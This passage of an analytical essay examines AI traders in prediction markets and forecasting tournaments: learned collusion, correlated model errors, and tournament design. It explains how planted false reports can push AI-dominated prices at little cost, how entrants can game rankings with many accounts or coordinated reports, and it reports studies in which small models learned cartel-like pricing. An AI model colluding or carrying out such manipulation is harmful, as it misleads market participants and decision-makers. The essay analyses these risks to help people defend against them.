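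They also tested language models. Most of the cartel-like results came from rules that ignored market conditions. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned through reinforcement to order exactly the value shown in its prompt, whether or not it had a rival. Tran and Yu's formulas show how misleading the results of such a rule can be. Suppose two traders each order one unit per unit of value in markets with different amounts of noise:

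| Noise relative to the spread of values | Collusion index (0 = competition, 1 = cartel) | Average price move as a share of the right move | Squared pricing error as a share of its level before trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −7.3 | 189% | 101% |
| 1 | −1.7 | 94% | 23% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 47% | 50% |

In all three cases, two competing traders who adjusted to the market would move the price 67% of the way to the true value, leaving an error of 33%. The fixed rule looks like collusion in the noisiest market, where each order moves the price least. In the least noisy market, the same rule makes the price overshoot so far that the error is no smaller than before anyone traded. Many event contracts are thinly traded, so an AI trader that doesn't adjust its order size could do more damage there than one that colludes.

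GPT-5.5, a more capable model, did not have this problem when allowed to reason before trading. It traded almost exactly the amount expected under competition in both thin and deep markets. The opponents that small models faced in training also affected what they learned. In a pricing game, copies of Qwen3-0.6B trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its price cuts, which made undercutting unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Copies trained against themselves learned to charge a fixed markup and ignore their rivals.

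### From small markets to open ones

One confused trader could do more harm in Galanis's markets than on a busy election contract. With b = 100, moving the price from 0.50 to 0.99 costs £391, and every trader had £1,000, so whoever traded last could set almost any price. In the easy and hard versions, each fact was also known to only one trader, so a single misreading could lead the others to the wrong conclusion. On a busy election contract, thousands of people hold overlapping evidence, and no ordinary trader has enough money to set the price alone. The experiment is closer to an obscure contract with few traders, such as those on DAGGRE.

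Older experiments suggest that good market rules can make up for poor traders when the traders already know what the goods are worth to them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder in which programs bid at random but never accepted a loss. Their markets captured nearly as much of the possible gains from trade as markets with human traders. Because the programs knew what the goods were worth to them, the market only had to match buyers with sellers. In an event market, traders have to discover what the contract is worth, and Galanis's markets failed to do this even though the market maker always offered to trade.

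Learned collusion is probably less stable in an open market than in a simulation with a fixed set of traders. Dou and colleagues argue that no trader would adopt a better algorithm, because the others would copy it and everyone's profits would shrink. The prospect of lower profits may deter a trader who already benefits from the collusion, but a newcomer doesn't have those profits to lose.

Suppose a third informed trader joins the two cartel members in the earlier example and maximises only its own profit, while they and the market maker behave as before. The price moves 75% of the way to the true value instead of 50%, and the squared pricing error falls from 47% to 28%. If the cartel punishes the newcomer by trading harder on its own information, the price moves even closer to the true value.

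The newcomer needs the same information as the cartel members. This is easy to get when the evidence is public and anyone can buy a capable model to read it, but much harder when only two firms have paid for a private survey. The newcomer must also avoid learning to trade too cautiously, as the others did. If every new trader runs the same learning program, adding traders will reduce the error by less than this calculation suggests.

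## Correlated errors among AI models

A new trader that runs the same program as the other traders will usually make the same mistakes, so a market can gain thousands of AI traders without gaining much independent judgment. The more strongly their errors are correlated, the less independent judgment they add.

### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose N forecasters are right on average, each makes errors with variance s², and any two of them have errors with correlation r. To get the variance of their average forecast, add up N variances and N(N − 1) covariances and divide by N²:

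(N s² + N(N − 1) r s²) / N² = (s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The average of n independent forecasters has an error variance of s²/n. The two variances are equal when

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

which is the effective number of forecasters. As N grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation r | Effective number, N = 10 | Effective number, N = 1,000 | Ceiling, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
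| 0.30 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.70, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and adding another 990 barely raises that number. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so even a very large human crowd may be equivalent to only three to ten independent forecasters.

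The effective number measures how much averaging helps, not how good each forecaster is. Ten copies of an excellent model can beat ten independent forecasters whose error variance is ten times as large.

### What a shared error does to a price

In the earlier example of Kyle's model, the starting price is 0.50 and the contract's value has a variance of 0.04. Suppose every AI trader sees the true value plus an error with variance 0.01, and the error is the same for all of them. A trader who knows these variances moves her estimate 80% of the way from 0.50 to what she sees. The remaining variance is

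0.04 × 0.01 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.008

so the price is typically wrong by about 9 percentage points. Ten traders with independent errors of the same size could together reduce the variance to 0.001. With a shared error it stays at 0.008, however many traders there are and however much money they have. Extra capital only brings the price to their common estimate more quickly.

Competition between informed traders also helps less when they share this error. In Kyle's model, six traders who know the exact value leave a variance of about 0.006, while six with the shared error leave about 0.013.

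The price becomes less accurate if traders mistake copies for independent sources. Someone who sees ten matching estimates and treats them as independent will move 98% of the way to the shared estimate and expect a typical error of 3 points, but the actual error will be about 10. Aldridge makes a similar point about the experiments in which random traders produced efficient markets. Those results assume that the traders' errors are independent, so they may not hold when the errors are correlated.

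### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

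Some of this similarity arises because one model builds on another, as with two Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But a Google model and a model from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Counting brand names can therefore badly overstate how many different models a market contains.

More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. On the Stanford leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added 2 points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, higher accuracy added 5 points and coming from the same company added about 7.

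The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are much more plausible than others. Accurate models mostly fail on the hardest questions, where one wrong answer may stand out as plausible or the official answer may itself be wrong. Even models with nothing in common would agree on some of these questions.

Similar errors limit how accurate a majority vote among models can be. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. Correlated errors don't explain the whole gap, because a majority vote also counts the weakest model as much as the best one.

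Spiro tested actual forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77. The models were less accurate than the human crowd, with Brier scores of 0.161 to 0.183 compared with the crowd's 0.084.

That correlation overstates how much the models share mistakes, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. If two forecasters say about 50% before each toss of a fair coin, their errors will be almost perfectly correlated even though neither has made a mistake. The human crowd's score of 0.084 limits how much of the correlation this can explain. Even if that score were entirely due to chance, Spiro's figures imply that the remaining part of the models' errors would have a correlation of about 0.5.

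The models also answered without searching the web, so they were all missing the same news. Newer models that can search should have fewer of these shared gaps, although they may all find the same article.

### Ten copies of one model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) put ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, into an LMSR market with b = 100. Each copy started with $100 and traded on 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. For each question, a copy saw the current prices, chose an answer, stated its confidence, and bought shares only if that confidence exceeded the price. The copies' answers varied because language models choose their words partly at random, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.70, which gives an effective number of about 1.4 independent forecasters.

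Begin and colleagues conclude that the ten-agent market, which was right 67.6% of the time, failed to match a single copy, which was right 70.2% of the time. But this 2.6-point gap is smaller than the market's margin of error of 5.2 points. They report the same accuracy and margin for a market in which one of the ten agents was an adversary. Two other sets of markets with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%. With 5, 20 or 40 copies, accuracy ranged from 66.0% to 69.6%, with no clear trend. The experiment gives good evidence that extra copies didn't improve accuracy, but little evidence that they reduced it.

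The correlation of 0.70 may also be unusually high. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and models trained on the same internet text are especially likely to share those. The agents had no private information and almost always reported 90% to 100% confidence. Larger models could behave differently, though a panel of them may not be much more diverse. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites Kohli's finding that nine frontier models acting as judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

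### Does preference training make models more alike?

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the preferred answer in each pair. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after this step. The last column below combines their figures using a formula from Gorbett and colleagues. If two copies are each wrong with probability p and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong with probability p² + r p(1 − p).

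| Model | Accuracy of one copy | Error correlation | Chance that two copies are both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before | 64.4% | 0.56 | 25% |
| 8 billion parameters, after | 66.7% | 0.80 | 29% |
| 70 billion parameters, before | 67.9% | 0.47 | 20% |
| 70 billion parameters, after | 78.1% | 0.75 | 18% |

The last column also gives a Brier score, as a percentage. It is the score of a very large crowd of copies of a model, where the crowd's forecast for each answer is the share of copies that choose it. By that measure, preference training made a crowd of copies of the small model worse and a crowd of copies of the large model slightly better, because the large model's gain in accuracy outweighed its loss of diversity.

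A second comparison, using a model trained at Princeton, produced a larger increase, from 0.18 to 0.64. But the earlier version was right only 54% of the time, and near-random answers can't have strongly correlated errors.

For the same reason, making copies more random is a poor remedy. When Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54, but accuracy stayed at about 70%. Averaging many random answers from one model mostly recovers the answer it gives most often. If that answer is wrong, extra copies won't fix it.

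Begin and colleagues had more success when they gave each copy a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Varying the randomness between copies lowered the correlation to 0.45, but accuracy was 66.0%. Pairs of models from different families had the lowest correlation, 0.40, at which ten agents would count as 2.2 independent ones.

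### Markets with adversaries

Begin and colleagues also told some agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. The market was right 59.2% of the time with five adversaries out of ten agents, and 59.6% with nine. Groups of agents that debated instead of trading were right 67.3% of the time with five adversaries, but 44.0% with nine.

The market was resilient partly because the adversaries were incompetent. If they had reversed the honest agents' answers, the correlation between the two groups' errors would have been about −0.70, but it was −0.33. The small model apparently often failed to follow the instruction.

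In another test, adversaries skipped their bets whenever the true answer's price was above 0.65. With eight adversaries, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2%. Begin and colleagues describe this as deterrence, since overturning a confident price costs more. But they programmed the withdrawal, using a rule that depends on the true answer and removes adversaries exactly when the market is already right. Someone with a large stake outside the market may still pay to attack then.

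### Capable traders with the same false information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations. They removed the part of each order that responded to the gap between price and value, then measured how similar the rest was. Among the 21 pairs of models, those with higher average scores on general ability tests traded more alike. The part that the models shared had a variance of 0.010, about half of a single model's 0.021. Averaging any number of models like these could therefore reduce the variance by only about half.

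The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent observations, and one or two weak models could account for much of the trend. The similar behaviour can include sensible reactions to analysts' opinions or to cash running low, as well as errors.

Ross and colleagues then tested how such similarity affects prices. They simulated an asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market mixed copies of one language model with noise traders, and the models received a noisy estimate of the true value. As the models' share of the market grew, the price followed the true value more closely, so traders who agree can be useful when their information is good. With no noise traders left, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

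In a further test, every agent also received eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The error now grew with the models' share, and reached five to seven times the error of a market with only noise traders. Every order moved the price toward the true value when the comments were irrelevant, but when they were false, only 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, was misled the most, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

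This was close to a worst case. The comments were unanimous, never stopped and told the agents to trade on the lower value, and the agents couldn't check them against another source. Most importantly, nobody on the other side of the trades knew the truth. A few well-funded traders who ignored the comments could have made a lot of money by correcting the price. Ross and colleagues' test therefore shows how far AI traders can push a price, but not how long it would stay wrong in an open market.

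### Why false evidence can be cheaper than trading

Moving a price by trading costs more when there is more money in the market. A manipulator who pushes an LMSR price from 0.50 to 0.64, when 0.50 is right, loses about $4 on average if the liquidity parameter b is 100 and about $41,000 if b is 1 million. A false report costs the same to write in both cases, and it can affect every contract and exchange whose traders read it.

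Suppose AI traders with 70% of a market's money read a planted report and raise their estimate from 0.50 to 0.70, while the other traders stay at 0.50. The price, taken as the average of traders' estimates weighted by wealth, rises to 0.64. A manipulator who bet as if the event were certain would need 28% of all the money in the market to move the price that far himself.

The manipulator may even profit from the lie, by buying contracts at 0.50 before he publishes the report and selling them at 0.64 afterwards. The misled AI traders bear most of the losses, so he can repeat the trick without running out of money. The self-correction argument depends on him losing money to the people who restore the price.

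A false report has to go uncorrected long enough to affect a decision. If a named official can deny it within an hour, prices may recover quickly. A fabricated news story also leaves evidence for investigators. The method is better suited to claims that are hard to check before a decision, such as a rumour about private negotiations. Checking more websites does not help if they all repeat the same report.

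A manipulator may be able to sway AI traders without using false facts. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three small model families (Llama, Qwen and Mistral). When they added explanations to a layoff announcement, Mistral's share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57.4%. Across 30 pairs of markets, the agents' orders shifted from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells.

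In a larger test, Li and Bandyopadhyay added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to otherwise identical facts about six company events. Net buying fell for all six events in both of two separately worded versions. The added length may itself have had some effect, and the experiment had no true value to compare the price with. But it shows that the wording of news can change which models trade, so a market with several kinds of model may still receive most of its orders from one of them.

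The owner of a popular model is better placed than any outsider to profit from it. *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (2024) points out that a chatbot collects private information from its users' questions. Even if the chatbot were usually right, an occasional misleading answer could create a trading opportunity for its owner.

### Does it help to use models from different companies?

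Researchers disagree about how much sharing a provider matters, partly because they measure different things. Ross and colleagues found that it didn't significantly predict how similarly two models traded, and concluded that adding providers doesn't address the main cause of correlated failures. But the models they list come from four companies, two from each, so only about three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. A test with so few same-provider pairs could easily miss a real effect. Kim and colleagues compared tens of thousands of pairs and found a modest one.

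Begin and colleagues' figures suggest a larger benefit, since the correlation was about 0.70 within a family and 0.40 between families. In the earlier example, where each trader's error has a variance of 0.01, these correlations mean that 0.004 of the variance is common to all models, 0.003 is common to one family and 0.003 is specific to a single agent. With many agents from one family, the variance left in the price is 0.0060. With four equally represented families it is 0.0042, a reduction of more than a quarter. Even an unlimited number of families would leave 0.0036, so mixing families can remove at most about 40%.

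A lower error correlation doesn't help if the added models are less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgments from the internal activity of 15 open models. For one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

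Their formula shows why the effect is so small. If two models are each wrong on 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of those claims. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26 and the share both get wrong to 8.2%. But if the replacement is wrong on 25% of false claims, that share is 9.5%, which removes almost all the benefit.

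*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best mix of five forecasts on 113 real-world questions. On its scoring scale, answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The best mix had two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it ranked only third on its own. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

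Aitchison and colleagues chose the best of 101 combinations using the same questions they scored it on, so luck may have inflated the gain. They also give no margins of error. Their result still fits well with the theory that a forecaster gains little from adding a second model whose mistakes are similar to the first's, but can gain from an equally good one that makes different mistakes. *When Machines Disagree* (Cheng, Hu and Li, 2026) also finds that six leading models' predictions of stock returns from headlines differ systematically by provider.

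Models from different companies still share errors when they read the same false report. Giving agents different evidence addresses this problem. In the idealised model in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), each document contains an independent error, and agents that read different documents produce a more accurate average forecast than agents that all read the same ones. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), also reports that dividing the evidence between agents avoids herding. A tournament organiser who runs several agents can easily divide the evidence between them. An exchange can't assign reading to its customers, but it can avoid giving every customer's agent the same built-in news feed.

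An exchange can also look for some shared errors before contracts settle. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It misses shared errors when the models answer consistently, such as when both confidently expect the wrong candidate to win.

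### Evidence from stock trading

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying more than 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three together were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

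These figures overstate how alike the models were. Zhang didn't count a recommendation to hold as a call, so the comparison leaves out every case in which one model recommended buying and another recommended holding. Only 189 cases remained, although Claude alone made 1,109 calls. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls and Claude in only 1.8%. And when three models all recommend buying, they are automatically right or wrong together. The data do suggest that the models lean toward buying, which would matter in an event market if they also lean toward "Yes". All three models Spiro tested did, overestimating the chance of a "Yes" outcome by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

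Many people now trade with the help of the same chatbot. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared US stock trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times on the five previous trading days. During outages, individual investors traded 5.6% less. Stocks also moved together less, with a single common factor explaining 11% of short-term price movements across the market, compared with 17% at other times. When ChatGPT was available, price movements after heavy selling by individuals tended to reverse within days, which suggests overreaction. There was no such reversal after heavy buying.

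Some of the difference may come from lower trading volume rather than more varied opinions. The study had no data on which investors used ChatGPT or what they asked it. If some investors switched to another chatbot during an outage, the measured effect would be smaller than the true one.

Other studies find that the same technology improved prices. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that trading with AI help made stock prices more informative in the long run. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study by Aghbabali, Chung and Huh of companies with detailed, complex filings. After ChatGPT's launch, orders for their shares became more one-sided, but professional investors lost some of their information advantage.

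*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models AI advice as making each trader better informed but also making traders' errors more alike. The benefit of better information is larger at first, but the harm from shared errors eventually outweighs it. In the paper's data on US companies, the gains in efficiency peaked about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch. Models and users have changed a great deal since then, so the date is less useful than the finding that wider use can eventually reduce the benefit.

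### Betting against a shared error

A trader with a better model can also profit from a shared error. In the earlier example of Kelly bettors, traders with 90% of the money estimated a 70% chance for an event whose true probability was 50%, which set the price at 0.68. If those traders all use the same model, a trader with the right estimate can buy "No" for 32 cents when it is worth 50, an expected return of 56%. Another trader using the popular model has almost nothing to gain, because the price is already close to the model's estimate.

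Prediction markets, unlike votes and simple averages, reward people for using models that differ from everyone else's. Kim and colleagues cite a model by Raghavan in which a competitor can do better with a different language model than with the most accurate one. Ross and colleagues worry that every company will choose the most capable model even though they would all be better off using a variety of models. That problem should be less severe in a prediction market, because the tenth trader to use the best model earns little.

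*TimeSeek* (2026) offers some evidence that models can profit by betting against the market price. Across its ten models, the correlation between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's was only 0.19 to 0.41. When the price was near 50% and Claude's forecast differed from it by more than 20 points, Claude won in 81% of 68 cases. When the price strongly favored one outcome, Claude won in only 20% of the 81 cases with a difference that large. A trader who bets against every such price because it might reflect a shared error will probably lose money.

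She also needs to know that she is right. If five leading models give 70% and hers gives 50%, she may reasonably doubt hers, especially if she thinks the five reached their answers independently. If she starts with little money, she could need dozens of settled questions to gain much influence over the price.

Using a different model also doesn't help when every model lacks the same fact. If the only public evidence about a factory closure is a false press release, a model that is better at interpreting press releases will still get it wrong unless someone gathers new information, for example by calling the factory.

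## Forecasting tournaments with AI entrants

Unlike markets, tournaments don't reward people for betting against a shared error, so the accuracy of the combined forecast depends on how the organiser scores, weights and admits entrants. These choices matter more now that anyone can cheaply enter one capable AI forecaster or fifty.

### How well AI systems forecast

The best specialised AI systems now roughly match top human forecasters on ordinary questions about public events. ForecastBench, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Its Brier Index converts a Brier score B into 100 × (1 − √B), so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best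 specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning.

The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The scores of the leading system, from Cassi AI, did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41). An earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, showed the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected parity for November.

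But the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters made all their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their questions from prediction platforms had settled, along with 521 that ForecastBench generated from databases. The AI systems answered up to 3,076 later platform questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the institute warns that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

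Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with superforecaster results from two years ago. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, it adds that the superforecasters answered many questions under severe time pressure and without working in teams. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but both points are reasons to think that 68.9 understates what superforecasters can do.

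Metaculus runs a more direct test, in which bots and its Pro Forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against a team of ten Pros, where 0 means equal accuracy (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. The bots therefore gave actual outcomes about 0.3% less probability than the Pros did, compared with about 18% less in the second quarter of 2025, when they scored −20.03.

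In the spring 2026 season, the bots scored −1.25 on 99 shared questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, according to Metaculus. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer.

AI systems also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. On 20 August 2026, with the summer contest still running, they held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI entrants, considers such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

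These scores may not carry over to every kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. He notes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. A tournament that combined their forecasts would have made the same error, regardless of how it weighted them.

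### Forecasting skill and copied prices

A bot can score well by copying someone else's forecast. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and a similar platform, and entrants can see the price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that an entrant who submitted that number would have scored 70.93 on these questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying would have.

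ForecastBench also runs its own simple bots with and without the market price. Their median score was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still lower than if they had copied the price exactly. Good Judgment quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The due-date price was slightly harder to beat than the price entrants saw, because it included ten more days of news.

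Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two because other people had already singled them out. That argument is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it had scored well on many of the same questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about general-purpose models and finds that superforecasters added much more.

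Models have some forecasting skill even without prices or web search. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the wording of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On the later half, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for predicting the average rate of "Yes" outcomes on every question. This small advantage may be inflated, because some questions had settled before the newest model's training data ended.

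If entrants copy market prices, someone can manipulate a tournament's forecast without entering it. Suppose 30 of 50 entrants copy the price of an obscure Manifold contract. A 5-point push like Rasooly and Rozzi's, which cost about $2 at most, would raise the tournament's mean forecast by 3 points and its median by 5.

An organiser can reduce copying by asking questions that no market covers, or by rewarding entrants only for improving on the market price. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, but an organiser can't hide a public price from a bot that searches the web. A rule against using prices would make forecasts less accurate for the entrants who obeyed it. A model can also learn to imitate a market during training. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small models to match Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. Such a model may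 repeat traders' habitual mistakes even when it can't see the current price.

### Thirty copies of one model

Suppose 20 people enter a tournament and forecast an event whose true probability is 0.30. Five report 0.20, five report 0.25, five report 0.35 and five report 0.40, so their mean and median are both 0.30. Then 30 copies of one model join, and all report 0.70.

The organiser might also weight entrants by their records. In this example, the past Brier score is 0.20 for each person and 0.15 for the model, and each account's weight is one divided by its score.

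| Combined forecast | 20 people | With 30 copies | With the copies counted as one entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Weighted by record | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The median usually protects a forecast against a few extreme entries, but here it does worst because the copies are a majority of the entries. With 19 copies instead of 30, the median would have been 0.40. Weighting by track record makes the mean slightly worse, because the model has a good record and the organiser counts it 30 times.

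Counting the copies as one entrant almost removes the error, but it makes the forecast less accurate when the model is right. If the true probability were 0.70, the three methods would give only 0.32 to 0.35. The ideal weights depend on how accurate each entrant is and how often entrants make the same mistakes. An organiser would struggle to estimate how often mistakes are shared from past results, because the 173 bots in Metaculus's spring season form 14,878 pairs and the season had only 297 questions. A practical compromise is to group entrants by owner and underlying model, combine the forecasts within each group, and then weight the groups by their records.

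In Metaculus's results, the bots' score against the Pros depends heavily on which bots are included. In summer 2026, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Metaculus chose the ten-bot team by its results on questions the Pros didn't answer, so luck on the shared questions didn't affect the choice. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

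Track records also go out of date, because an owner can replace the model behind an account and keep the weight that the old model built up. The organiser can require owners to declare new versions and can start each one with a low weight, but then the newest models, which are often the best, will have little influence at first.

### Prizes for first place

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) that most real competitions rank entrants and pay only those at the top, which can reward exaggerated forecasts even under a proper scoring rule. They quote one contestant who searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

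Suppose ten entrants all believe an event has a 60% chance, and the one with the best score on that question wins a prize. If they all report 0.60, each has a 10% chance of winning the tie-break. If one of them reports 0.70 instead, she wins outright whenever the event happens, so her chance of the prize rises to 60%, while her expected squared error rises only from 0.24 to 0.25. Once several entrants exaggerate, others can gain by going further or by exaggerating in the opposite direction. An AI entrant can simulate its rivals and work out how much to exaggerate.

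The simplest remedy is to pay every entrant according to a proper score. The organiser must then split the prize money into many small payments, which attract less attention than one large prize. Witkowski and colleagues propose keeping the single prize but awarding it by lottery. If each entrant's score is one minus her squared error, her chance of winning among n entrants is

1/n + (her score − the average score of the others)/n

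In the example, reporting 0.70 now lowers her chance of winning from 10% to 9.9%, so she does best by reporting honestly. But the lottery rewards skill only weakly, since even a perfect forecaster facing nine who are always completely wrong wins just 20% of the time.

Their other design holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster almost always wins. Honest forecasting is an entrant's best strategy only if news about one question wouldn't change their forecasts on the others. This condition fails when many questions depend on the same election.

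This design can also need thousands of questions. On ForecastBench, the gap between the best AI system and an untuned model corresponds to about 0.055 in squared error. If one of ten entrants had that advantage over all the others, its expected lead over any one rival would match the typical effect of luck only after about 5,500 questions.

### One owner with many accounts

Both lotteries give every account a chance of winning, so an owner with 40 of the 50 accounts would win about 80% of the time. Extra accounts also help in ordinary rankings. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions, and ten of them are about independent events with a 50% chance. An owner with 1,024 accounts can give each account a different combination of 0% and 100% forecasts on those ten questions, and one account will get all ten right. If its other forecasts are as good as an honest rival's, its average Brier score will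 be 0.025 better, which is more than the 0.017 by which superforecasters recently led the best AI systems.

Owners of AI entrants can benefit from luck without planning to. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster observes that if enough AI systems are tested, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. A system that gives past winners more weight would then give a lucky account too much influence on the next set of questions.

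Running several bots is normal and often useful. Metaculus' *FutureEval* programme offers bot developers $175,000 a year in prizes. In its spring tournament, two bots with the Preseen name finished in the top ten, and Metaculus itself ran more than 60 bots to compare models. An organiser can allow this but have each verified owner nominate, before the questions settle, only one account to count for prizes and the combined forecast.

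Verification costs money and puts off people who want to stay anonymous. It also doesn't stop an owner from recruiting friends to register accounts. The organiser can look for accounts whose forecasts match too closely or split neatly across the possible outcomes, but honest entrants who use the same popular model will also produce matching forecasts.

### Coordinated reports

Accounts can also earn more by coordinating if the organiser pays each one separately under a proper scoring rule. Suppose one account believes an event has a 40% chance and another believes 80%. If both report honestly, their squared errors add up to 0.40 if the event happens and 0.80 if it doesn't. If both report 60% instead, the totals are 0.32 and 0.72. Coordinating lowers their combined error by 0.08 in either case, and they can split the extra payment.

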